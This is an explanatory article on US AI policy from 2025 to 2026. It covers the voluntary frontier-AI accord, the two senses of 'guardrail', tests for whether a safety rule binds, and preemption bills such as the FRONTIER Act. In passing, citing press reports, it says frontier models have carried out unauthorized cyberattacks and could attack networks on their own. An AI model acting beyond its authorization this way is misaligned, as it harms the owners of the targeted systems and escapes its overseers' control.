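# AI guardrails, deregulation and binding safety rules

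## What policymakers mean by guardrails and by deregulation

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a guardrail is any measure meant to keep AI within safe limits, whether or not the law requires it. The term covers both an act of Congress and a company's promise to test its own product, so people who call for guardrails can want very different policies.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, backed him the same weekend. US President Donald Trump responded on social media on 14 September that the only control or guardrails AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. On 29 September he signed a one-page voluntary accord with the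 leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as "deliberately light-touch".

Critics described the accord more harshly. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, summarized it as "We agree not to be regulated", with "Trust us" at the end. Before the accord, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) had used the word "deregulation" for the administration's plans to stop American states from writing their own AI laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 30 October, also uses the phrase "generally deregulatory approach".

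Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many of them want AI legislation. On 1 December it was still unclear what form that legislation would take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The debate is mostly about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model is built for more than one job, so the same model can draft a contract, write software and, with the right tools, act on a computer network. Frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

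Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a fixed threshold because the frontier moves, and one option is to count the operations used to train a model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), HB 286, a Utah bill that failed in 2026, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. A bill in the US House of Representatives has the same 10^26 threshold. This threshold measures the size of a training run, which is only a proxy for what the model can do.

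### Two senses of "guardrail"

Engineers usually use "guardrail" to mean a component, such as a filter that checks a user's request before the model processes it, a filter that checks the answer, or a limit on which files and websites the model can open. They can test such a guardrail by trying to get past it. Policymakers use the word for almost any arrangement that makes harm less likely, including statutes, audits, agreements between governments and promises. On 14 September, a policymaker used it to refer to a person.

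The accord contains guardrails in both senses. Its signatories agreed, in Baker Botts' summary, to run internal controls that keep models from hacking into technical systems. The controls are guardrails in the engineer's sense. The promise to run them is a guardrail in the policymaker's sense, and it is all that keeps the controls in place. A developer may be free to switch off an excellent filter, or required by law to install one that doesn't work. So a customer who hears that a model "has guardrails" still doesn't know who could insist on them.

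In policy debates, the word "guardrails" is loose enough that people with opposing views use it. Trump told CNBC on 2 July 2026, "You need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible," as Subramanian reported in *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*. Amodei, who wants the law to require outside audits, wrote on 12 September that damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars "without the necessary guardrails", as quoted in Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same month, a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), refers to Congress's work to "codify guardrails on frontier AI". Trump uses the word to mean minimal government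 action, while the coalition uses it to mean a statute, as does Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

A policymaker can treat guardrails and regulation as opposites. On 19 November Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or how they would apply. The term could cover a treaty, a telephone line or a sentence in a communiqué.

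### Light touch, promises and deregulation

Light-touch regulation imposes few or flexible legal duties and leaves companies much choice in how to meet them. For example, a law might require every employer to have a fire plan but let the employer decide what goes in it. An employer without a plan would still be breaking the law. The accord that Basu calls "light-touch" does not meet this definition, because it contains no legal duties.

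A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to, such as a supermarket's announcement that it will stop selling eggs from caged hens by a certain year. Self-regulation goes further because an industry writes its own rules and checks its members, as American film studios do when their trade association puts age ratings on films. The September accord is a voluntary commitment that includes a plan for some self-regulation later, since the companies also said they would meet to set standards.

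Deregulation is a change that removes, weakens or blocks legal duties, measured against the rules in force or due to take effect. A state deregulates hair braiding when it stops requiring braiders to hold a licence. Declining to write a new rule is not deregulation. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to terminate his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Those measures had included reporting on risky models, according to Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over*, so ending them was deregulation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The letter helped to stop the bill, but it removed no existing duty because the bill had never been law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights does not distinguish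 between these two cases when it accuses the administration of minimising regulations "whether current or proposed".

The White House presents its removal of AI policies as an achievement. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and with a plan to remove onerous regulations. Deregulation is a neutral term here, and many people openly defend the practice.

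### Statutes, rules, guidance and orders

Whether a safeguard lasts depends a good deal on its legal form.

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds the people it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.
- An agency rule is a regulation that a government agency makes under powers a statute gives it, and it too has the force of law.
- Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or means to apply it, and by itself it creates no new duty.
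- An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, which the same president or a later one can cancel with a signature.

The Take It Down Act is a statute, so only Congress can repeal it. Trump signed it in May 2025, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as protection against deepfake exploitation online. Guidance is far easier to withdraw. In December 2026 the US Department of Education rescinded more than 100 guidance documents in one announcement. Education Week's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026) describes one of them, a 2024 text on when a school's use of an AI tool might lead to a civil-rights investigation. The civil-rights statutes behind that text did not change, but schools lost the department's account of how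 it would apply them.

Executive orders reach companies only indirectly. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order directing the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". He also asked Congress to put the new term into law, which he could not do alone. His order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the order made the review voluntary and cut the time for it to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version.

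Some official documents only recommend changes to the law. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy texts, lists them as proposed and not enacted, so they don't change anyone's duties until Congress acts on them.

### The two claims

The two terms reflect two claims that evidence can support or undermine. One is that a government can protect the public with few or no new mandates. The strongest version of this claim allows that AI may be harmful but relies on powers that governments already hold. Trump told the November summit that AI has "some bad elements". Fraud and hacking are already crimes, and Trump argued in September that Washington has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays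 need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. Officials can use such powers against a specific danger when it appears, while a legislature has to guess beforehand what the danger will be. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reports that some technology leaders doubt anyone can regulate something they do not entirely understand without losing some of its benefits.

Mistaken rules can also do harm. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of computer and communications companies, told a panel in December that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has warned that companies may use safety worries to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. A government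 can accept that rules do harm and still try to understand the technology. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to make sure that national-security agencies can understand what frontier models do, partly by consulting the developers.

Defenders of deregulation usually add that heavy rules would let China take the lead, which is the weakest part of their case as they put it. "China has virtually no controls," Trump said in July (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*), but Tech Brew reports that China already requires regulators to approve AI models before launch. A more careful version of the argument would be only that delay is a disadvantage in a close race, whatever the other side's rules are.

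The opposing view is that unenforceable safeguards leave companies as free as they would be with no rules. The strongest version of this argument does not assume bad faith. A promise makes a difference only when keeping it conflicts with the company's interests. If the company wrote the promise, decides what it means and faces no penalty for breaking it, it then has a commercial reason to reinterpret or drop it. A former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States for security risks argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord compels nothing and does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities. Outsiders may also fail to notice a breach. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated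 Press that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. A promise might also do harm if it leads legislators to believe the problem is already being handled, as Marcus's comment on the accord hints.

The claim that unenforceable safeguards leave a company as free as no rule would is a strong one. A single company that kept an expensive promise because its customers, investors or staff would have punished a breach would disprove it. Critics could still make the weaker claim that unenforceable safeguards tend to fail when the stakes are highest, which would be enough for most policy purposes.

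The claims that company promises are worthless and that new mandates are unnecessary can both be true, because a government might protect people by energetically prosecuting under existing laws. The FTC's investigation of leading AI companies is a step in that direction. Both claims can also be false, if promises restrain companies a little but the public needs much more protection. Showing that the accord does not restrain companies does not show that new mandates are necessary.

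A verdict on a policy therefore has to consider separately whether a given rule binds and whether the policy as a whole leaves the public with more or less protection. A rule binds if a company can breach it and someone outside the company can act on the breach. A federal statute could bind developers firmly and still reduce protection if it displaced stricter state laws. The House bill with the 10^26 threshold raises that worry because one section would bar states from imposing their own duties on audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. The accord binds nobody and repealed nothing. Klare reads the executive order of 2 June, and a national-security memorandum that followed it within days, as a turn towards caution. Whether that turn makes up for the measures Trump ended in 2025 depends on what each of them required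 and of whom.

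## How to tell whether a safety rule binds

The tests for a binding rule come mostly from treaty research, a classic work of legal philosophy, and American court decisions about natural gas and air pollution, none of which is about AI.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

No world government enforces treaties, so scholars of international relations have had to explain why some agreements bind governments more than others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades agreements on three scales. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds the parties, so that law determines what counts as a breach and what excuses one. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties such as courts have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes over it and perhaps add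 to it.

An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on European security, is moderately precise, but its signatories made it explicitly non-binding. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three scales, since it creates a legal duty, sets a clear limit and leaves disputes to the courts.

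Drafters can weaken an obligation even in a binding treaty. Most arms-control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and they leave that decision to the party alone. Other clauses require effort rather than results. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, which Abbott and colleagues regard as a weak legal obligation at best.

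Vagueness matters less when a court can interpret the rule. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour and a ban on reckless driving can both bind, although the first specifies in advance what is forbidden and the second leaves a court to decide afterwards, on the facts. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have made that phrase more definite case by case. Where no court has this role, the parties usually interpret vague rules for themselves, much as a company does when it promises "appropriate" testing and then decides what is appropriate.

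More precision can also mean less delegation, as *The Concept of International Delegation* points out, which is a good reason to grade the scales separately. At the 1998 conference that approved the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit the court's authority.

Parties often choose a loose commitment because it is easier to agree on and leaves room to adjust when nobody yet knows what the right rule would be. Loose commitments may also harden over time. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that was legally binding but mostly general, and two years later they added precise and elaborate rules in the Montreal Protocol. The ozone agreements are probably the best precedent for starting AI policy with loose commitments. But commitments don't always harden. The international whaling regime has changed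 in substance over the years, while its level of legalization has stayed about the same.

### Being obliged and having an obligation

A gunman threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money, and the man hands it over. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this case in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argued that the man was obliged to pay, but that nobody would say he had an obligation to. Calling him obliged mainly describes his beliefs and motives, because he expected harm and acted to avoid it. An obligation depends on a rule that applies to the person. Someone with a duty to report for military service still has that duty even if he is sure he will never be caught.

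Hart rejected the theory that having an obligation just means being likely to suffer for disobedience. On that theory, it would be a contradiction to say that a man who had bribed the police still had a duty to report for service, and it plainly isn't. His deeper objection was that a rule gives officials their justification for punishing, as well as helping people predict punishment.

The distinction between being obliged and having an obligation applies to AI developers. A developer might test its models as officials ask because it fears losing government contracts, so it is obliged to test though no rule requires it. Another might ignore a statute that nobody has ever enforced, but it still has an obligation to comply. An observer who looked only at their behavior would wrongly conclude that a rule bound the first developer and not the second.

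Hart thought there would be little point in talking about people's legal obligations in a country where penalties were not generally likely. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* goes further, arguing that state coercion is part of the definition of law and that Hart's arguments to the contrary were unsound from the start. Himma, who builds on Hart, holds that citizens have legal obligations because the state authorizes force against those who don't comply. In practice, one can test whether a rule binds without taking sides by asking what consequence the law authorizes, and treating the chance that officials will impose it as a separate matter.

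Hart also separated rules that impose duties on people "whether they wish to or not" from rules about how to create, change or cancel those duties. The distinction matters when a company writes a commitment for itself, because a company that can also cancel the commitment has to keep it only as long as it wishes.

### When American courts treat an agency document as binding

US agencies publish a great deal of text that looks like law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a proposal and take public comment before it issues a legislative rule, which has the force of law. The Act exempts general statements of policy. Agencies therefore have a reason to call what they issue policy, and courts have had to decide when that label is accurate.

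One test is whether people can still challenge the policy behind a rule when the agency applies it. The test comes from *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission*, a 1974 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. During a natural-gas shortage, the commission issued Order No. 467, which ranked the customers it thought pipelines should cut off last by how they used the gas rather than by what their contracts promised. The commission had given no notice and taken no comments, and electricity companies near the bottom of the list sued. The court sided with the commission because the order did not establish a "binding norm". In each later case, the commission would have to defend its ranking with evidence, "just as if the policy statement had never been issued", and any customer could challenge it. When an agency applies a legislative rule, people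 can argue about whether the facts fit the rule but generally can't challenge the policy behind it.

The court contrasted the gas order with broadcasting regulations that the Supreme Court considered in 1942. The Federal Communications Commission had announced that it would refuse licences to stations with certain kinds of network contract, and it argued that courts could no more review this announcement than a press release. Stations began cancelling their contracts at once, and the Supreme Court treated the announcement as a rule.

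A second test, from the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), is based on practical effects of this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had posted 19 pages of guidance on how often factories and power plants must monitor their emissions. The agency described the document as intended "solely as guidance", which the court dismissed as boilerplate, according to a note by the law firm Honigman. The judges looked instead at the agency's conduct and held that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if headquarters treats it as controlling in the field, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if the agency leads companies or state officials to believe that it will declare permits invalid unless they comply.

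Twenty years later, in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, applied a list of factors to another EPA document, on how small a source's effect on air quality had to be for state officials to disregard it. The factors were the document's actual legal effect, the agency's own description of it and whether the agency had applied it as if it were binding. The judges dismissed the challenge, largely because state officials remained "free to completely ignore" the document.

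In these cases, courts decide whether an agency followed the right procedure and whether they may review what it did. The rulings do not directly measure how well a document restrains companies, and a finding that guidance binds in practice can lead a court to set it aside. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000) records that the court set aside the monitoring guidance because it had impermissibly broadened a 1992 rule. Companies may therefore obey an informal demand for years and then be freed from it by a single lawsuit.

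An executive order affects companies less directly, because it instructs officials. It can still affect private citizens by changing how those officials carry out the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). But it has legal effect only if it rests on one of the president's own powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. Suppose a president orders an agency to make AI developers test their models. The developers have no new duty until the agency makes a rule, which it can do only if a statute allows it.

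### The eight questions

These ideas suggest eight questions to ask about any proposed safeguard.

1. What legal authority does it rest on? A company can challenge a demand that lacks authority, or just decline it. The gas commission had no power to impose its own plans on pipelines under the procedure it had chosen, so it resorted to "jawboning", as *Hercules Incorporated v. Federal Power Commission* describes its urging. A company's promise usually has no legal authority at all.

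2. Does it state a duty or an aim? The verb is the place to start. "Shall" normally creates a duty, while "intends to", "should" and "will endeavour to" normally don't. The rest of the sentence needs reading too, because a phrase such as "where the developer considers it practicable" can turn a duty back into an aim.

3. Could an outsider say that it was breached? At the bottom of the precision scale, Abbott and colleagues place rules for which it is impossible to determine whether conduct complies. A broad standard can pass this test if a court or regulator has the job of giving it content. Outsiders also need the facts. A perfectly clear rule about what happens inside a laboratory is of little use if nobody outside can find out what happened there.

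4. Can the company change it or withdraw from it alone? If it can, the rule lasts only as long as the company finds it convenient, which is Hart's point about who holds the power to cancel a duty. The answer is sometimes hidden. A statute may order a developer to follow its own safety framework, the document in which it sets out its tests and responses, and let the developer rewrite that document whenever it likes.

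5. Who outside the company checks? This is the part of delegation that matters most day to day, because a breach that nobody notices has no consequences. A public inspector with a right to enter and to demand records is a stronger check than an auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can replace.

6. What follows a breach? The answer should be a consequence that the law authorizes, such as a fine, an order to stop or a claim for damages. Bad publicity can hurt a company more than a small fine does, but it depends on whether anyone happens to care that week. How often officials have used their powers is worth finding out as well, though a duty does not disappear because they have been lax.

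7. Can the government waive, postpone or ignore it without giving reasons? A rule may bind companies on paper while officials are free to forget it. American courts ask something similar about policy statements. One of the criteria in Open Casebook's *Non-Legislative Rules* is whether a statement "genuinely leaves the agency and its decisionmakers free to exercise discretion". Exemptions can be sensible. If officials must publish their reasons, though, people who would lose protection have something to contest.

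8. Must the company reduce a risk, or only report it? Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave a rule's content out of their scales, since a toothless declaration and a strict statute can contain the same words. A test for safety rules has to put content back in. One of the regulations that the *Appalachian Power* court described limits lead smelters to 500 grams of lead emissions per tonne of metal produced, and also makes them check every week that dust is being removed from their hoppers. Without the limit, the weekly check would bind just as firmly and would allow any amount of lead into the air. A duty to plan for risks and act on the plan, known as management-based regulation, falls somewhere in between.

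The answers should not be combined into a single score. A huge fine does not make a rule binding if the rule only tells companies to "endeavour", and a promise does not become binding by being exact. A rule binds only if it has legal authority and imposes a real duty. Vagueness is easier to repair because a court can supply what the drafters left out, so Abbott and colleagues give precision the least weight when they rank agreements. A rule that does well on everything except the last question is a binding reporting rule. It may be useful, since regulators and customers can act on what they learn, but it is not a binding safety rule in the sense used here.

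### One clause in four wordings

Suppose a government wants developers to test frontier models for the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. Here are four invented versions of the clause, each with the relevant surrounding text.

- A, in a joint statement by companies: "Companies intend to test frontier models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release."
- B, in an agency's guidance: "Developers should test frontier models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. The agency may depart from this guidance in any case."
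- C, in a statute: "A developer shall test each frontier model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, by a method of its choosing, and shall send the results to the agency. The agency may fine a developer that does not."
- D, in a statute: "A developer shall not release a frontier model unless a laboratory approved by the agency has found that the model fails every attack on the agency's published list. The agency may fine a developer for a breach. It shall publish its reasons for any exemption and for any decision not to fine."

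| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None | Power to advise only | Statute | Statute |
| Duty or aim | Aim | Recommendation | Duty | Duty |
| Could an outsider call a breach? | Hardly | Only a departure from advice | Yes, if the test or report is missing | Yes |
| Can the company change it or withdraw alone? | Yes | It can ignore it | It can change the method | No |
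| Outside check | None | None required | Agency reads the company's results | Approved laboratory and agency |
| Consequence of a breach | Criticism | None in law | Fine | Fine |
| Can the government ignore it without reasons? | Nothing to enforce | Yes | Yes, by not fining | No |
| Reduce or report | Neither | Neither | Test and report | Reduce |

When the agency's guidance replaces the companies' statement, the companies can no longer rewrite the text, but a developer that skips the tests still breaks no law. If the agency began to punish developers for departing from its guidance, the practical-effect test would apply, and a court might well treat the guidance as a rule even though its wording had not changed. A reader therefore has to look at the agency's conduct as well as the wording.

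The statutory duty to test is the first version that a developer can breach in law, but only D makes release depend on the test result. Under the duty to test, a developer could comply by running a weak test. It could also run an excellent test, find that the model can break into a bank's network, send the agency the results and release the model the same day.

That doesn't make D the best policy. If the agency's list of attacks is poor, D keeps harmless models off the market and approves dangerous ones. C would let developers try different methods while the agency learns from the results. A legislature could reasonably prefer C for a few years, as long as it didn't call C a ban on dangerous releases.

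Small additions can undo a strong clause. Many treaties let a party leave after a notice period. If D let a developer opt out on 30 days' notice, it would still contain "shall not", the approved laboratory and the fine, but it would bind only developers that chose to stay.

### Whether bindingness is a matter of degree

One objection is that rules do not divide neatly into those that bind and those that don't. Abbott and colleagues agree that there is "no bright line" between legalized and other institutions, and they decline to rank some of their own cases. For example, they do not claim that a detailed but non-binding UN plan for sustainable development is necessarily more or less legalized than the binding but general ozone convention of 1985. On this view, calling a rule "binding" mostly reflects where the person judging it chose to draw the line, and a government could say with some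 justification that its voluntary accord binds a little.

Much of this is right, but we can still classify and compare rules. The judges in *Pacific Gas* quoted a scholar who had called the distinction between rules and policy statements a "fuzzy product", but decided that Order No. 467 was a policy statement. Many comparisons don't require drawing a line between binding and non-binding rules. D does at least as well as A on all eight questions and better on most, so D is more binding however we weight the questions.

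The weights matter when each of two rules is stronger on a different question. For example, a statute might forbid the release of dangerous models but give nobody the power to inspect or punish. It would demand more of developers than C does, but C would be easier to enforce. A single label would hide this difference, so an accurate assessment has to state the weakness of each rule.

Whether a safety rule binds can also change over time. Abbott and colleagues point out that even non-binding declarations can shape what people expect of one another and lead to more binding agreements later. A company's promise might become binding if a legislature copies it into a statute or a customer writes it into a contract. Until then, the possibility that it will become binding is no reason to count it as a duty.

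## How to tell whether a policy removes more than it adds

Deregulation is a change in legal duties, so identifying it requires comparing a new policy with a baseline set of rules. The answer depends on the baseline, and two people who disagree about whether a policy deregulates may have chosen different ones.

### Three baselines

The easiest baseline to establish is the rules in force the day before the policy, but it leaves out laws that a legislature has passed that do not yet apply.

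Colorado passed such a law, its AI Act, in 2024. The act covered "high-risk" systems and aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions in areas such as hiring and medicine, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

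The replacement took away duties that had been enacted but had never applied to anyone, so it removed something compared with the enacted rules but nothing compared with the rules in force. The enacted rules are the better baseline here, because the duties would have started within weeks if nobody had acted. A legislature that postpones a law, as the European Union did with some of its AI rules, also takes away the protection the law would have given in the meantime, even though the duties stay on the books.

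The hardest baseline to establish is the rules that states would probably pass if nobody stopped them. Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed, cleared a House committee without dissent before it failed in the state Senate, Broadband Breakfast reports. A federal ban that winter on state safety rules for frontier developers would not have removed any rule Utah had enacted, but it would have ended the bill's chances. Republican Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

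Forecasts like this should be discounted heavily, because most state AI bills don't become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. Treating every pending bill as a lost protection therefore overstates the loss several times over. Forecasts should still include likely laws, because a ban on state laws mainly affects laws that nobody has written yet.

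The comparison itself takes five steps.

1. List the duties that the policy adds.
2. List the duties that it removes, whether they are in force or due to take effect.
3. List the duties that it blocks, with an estimate of how likely each was.
4. Beside each duty, write whom it covers and for how long.
5. Mark which entries are already law and which are only proposals.

Comparing the number of duties a policy adds and removes is of little use, because an added duty makes up for a lost one only if it deals with the same risk and covers the same companies. For example, a new duty to protect children from chatbots does not replace a lost duty to report the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

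### What federal policy changed, from January 2025 to July 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty and leaving unfinished a regulation that the department had proposed in 2024 to make the reports regular. The revocation took away officials' legal claim to information, but it lifted no limit on what developers could release, because none had existed. The review that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary.

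That summer Congress came close to a much larger change, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, which left the law unchanged. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal safety standard, so the margin is poor evidence of how senators would vote on a bill that offered such a standard in exchange.

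Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the part of federal broadband money not meant for building networks. Neither measure immediately changed any developer's duties. The order has so far eliminated no state laws, and Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

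The federal policy may still have discouraged some state laws. A state legislator who expects a federal lawsuit and a smaller grant has reasons to weaken a bill, and Colorado did weaken its act while the Justice Department was suing. But a private company was suing too, and the timing doesn't show what Colorado would have done without outside pressure.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the December order had called for. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) argues that the deregulation described in most headlines is only part of the framework, because five of its seven parts seek new federal action on child safety, fraud, intellectual property, job training and energy. States would also keep their powers over child protection, consumer fraud, zoning and their own use of AI. On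 this reading, the framework adds more than it removes.

The other reading is limited to frontier development. The administration wanted Congress to stop states from regulating it and to avoid creating a new federal body that could. It preferred to rely on existing regulators, who know the industries where companies use AI, and on industry-written standards, which can change faster than regulations. The center thinks this may work reasonably well for familiar uses. But no existing regulator is responsible for setting mandatory safeguards for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a bioweapon or might attack computer networks on its own. In March the center still called such risks hypothetical, but models have since carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

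The five steps show that both readings are accurate. The proposed additions would mostly protect children, fraud victims and workers, while the proposed losses concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the White House also wanted to bar states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully, which belongs on the list of losses. The framework therefore proposed deregulating frontier safety, whatever its merits in other areas.

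The Federal Trade Commission followed on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The commission argued that statutes such as Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" wherever they clash with federal regulation. Preemption is implied when a court infers it from a conflict with federal law, without Congress having written it into a statute. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. An agency can sometimes displace state law by regulation if Congress has given it that power. But a policy statement is not a regulation, so even a final version would mainly be an argument that judges could accept or reject.

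| Action | What changed in law | What remained a proposal or a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | The reporting duty for large training runs ended | Nothing |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Nothing | A ten-year block on state AI laws, which failed |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | New orders to officials; limits on some grants to states | Lawsuits against state AI laws |
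| White House framework, March 2026 | Nothing | A federal law to displace state rules on AI development, with new federal measures on other subjects |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Nothing | A claim that federal law already displaces some state AI laws |

Only the revocation removed a legal duty from frontier developers. The proposals show the direction the administration was trying to take, but they did not change the law.

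### Ceilings and floors

When Congress legislates, the effect on state law depends heavily on whether one clause sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that lets stricter state rules stand, as the federal minimum wage does, while a ceiling bars states from going further. If the federal minimum wage were a ceiling, workers in states with higher minimums would lose the difference.

The labels given to these policies are not reliable. Lowenstein Sandler describes the March framework as a "federal floor" that would displace state regulation, but a standard that displaces stricter rules is a ceiling. The word "federalize" can also obscure the displacement of state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Frequently Asked Questions*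 (2026), from Trahan's office, lists three state laws on frontier developers that the draft would "federalize": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It separately lists California's rule on publishing summaries of training data as a law the draft would "preempt". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself makes no such distinction.

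The June draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate the use of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In exchange, the draft offered substantial new requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a licensed outside body to judge whether it was good enough. Serious incidents would have to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

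Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the existing state floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", a test that applies to any such bill. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

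The sponsors then narrowed the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws that don't single out developers. California's rules on training data and watermarks, which the June draft would have displaced in whole or in part, would probably survive.

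The bill as introduced drops the June version's three-year limit and would block state rules until Congress changed the law. Keith reported that Fiefia told a panel in Washington on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia was describing the June version, so his objection applies with more force to the bill as introduced.

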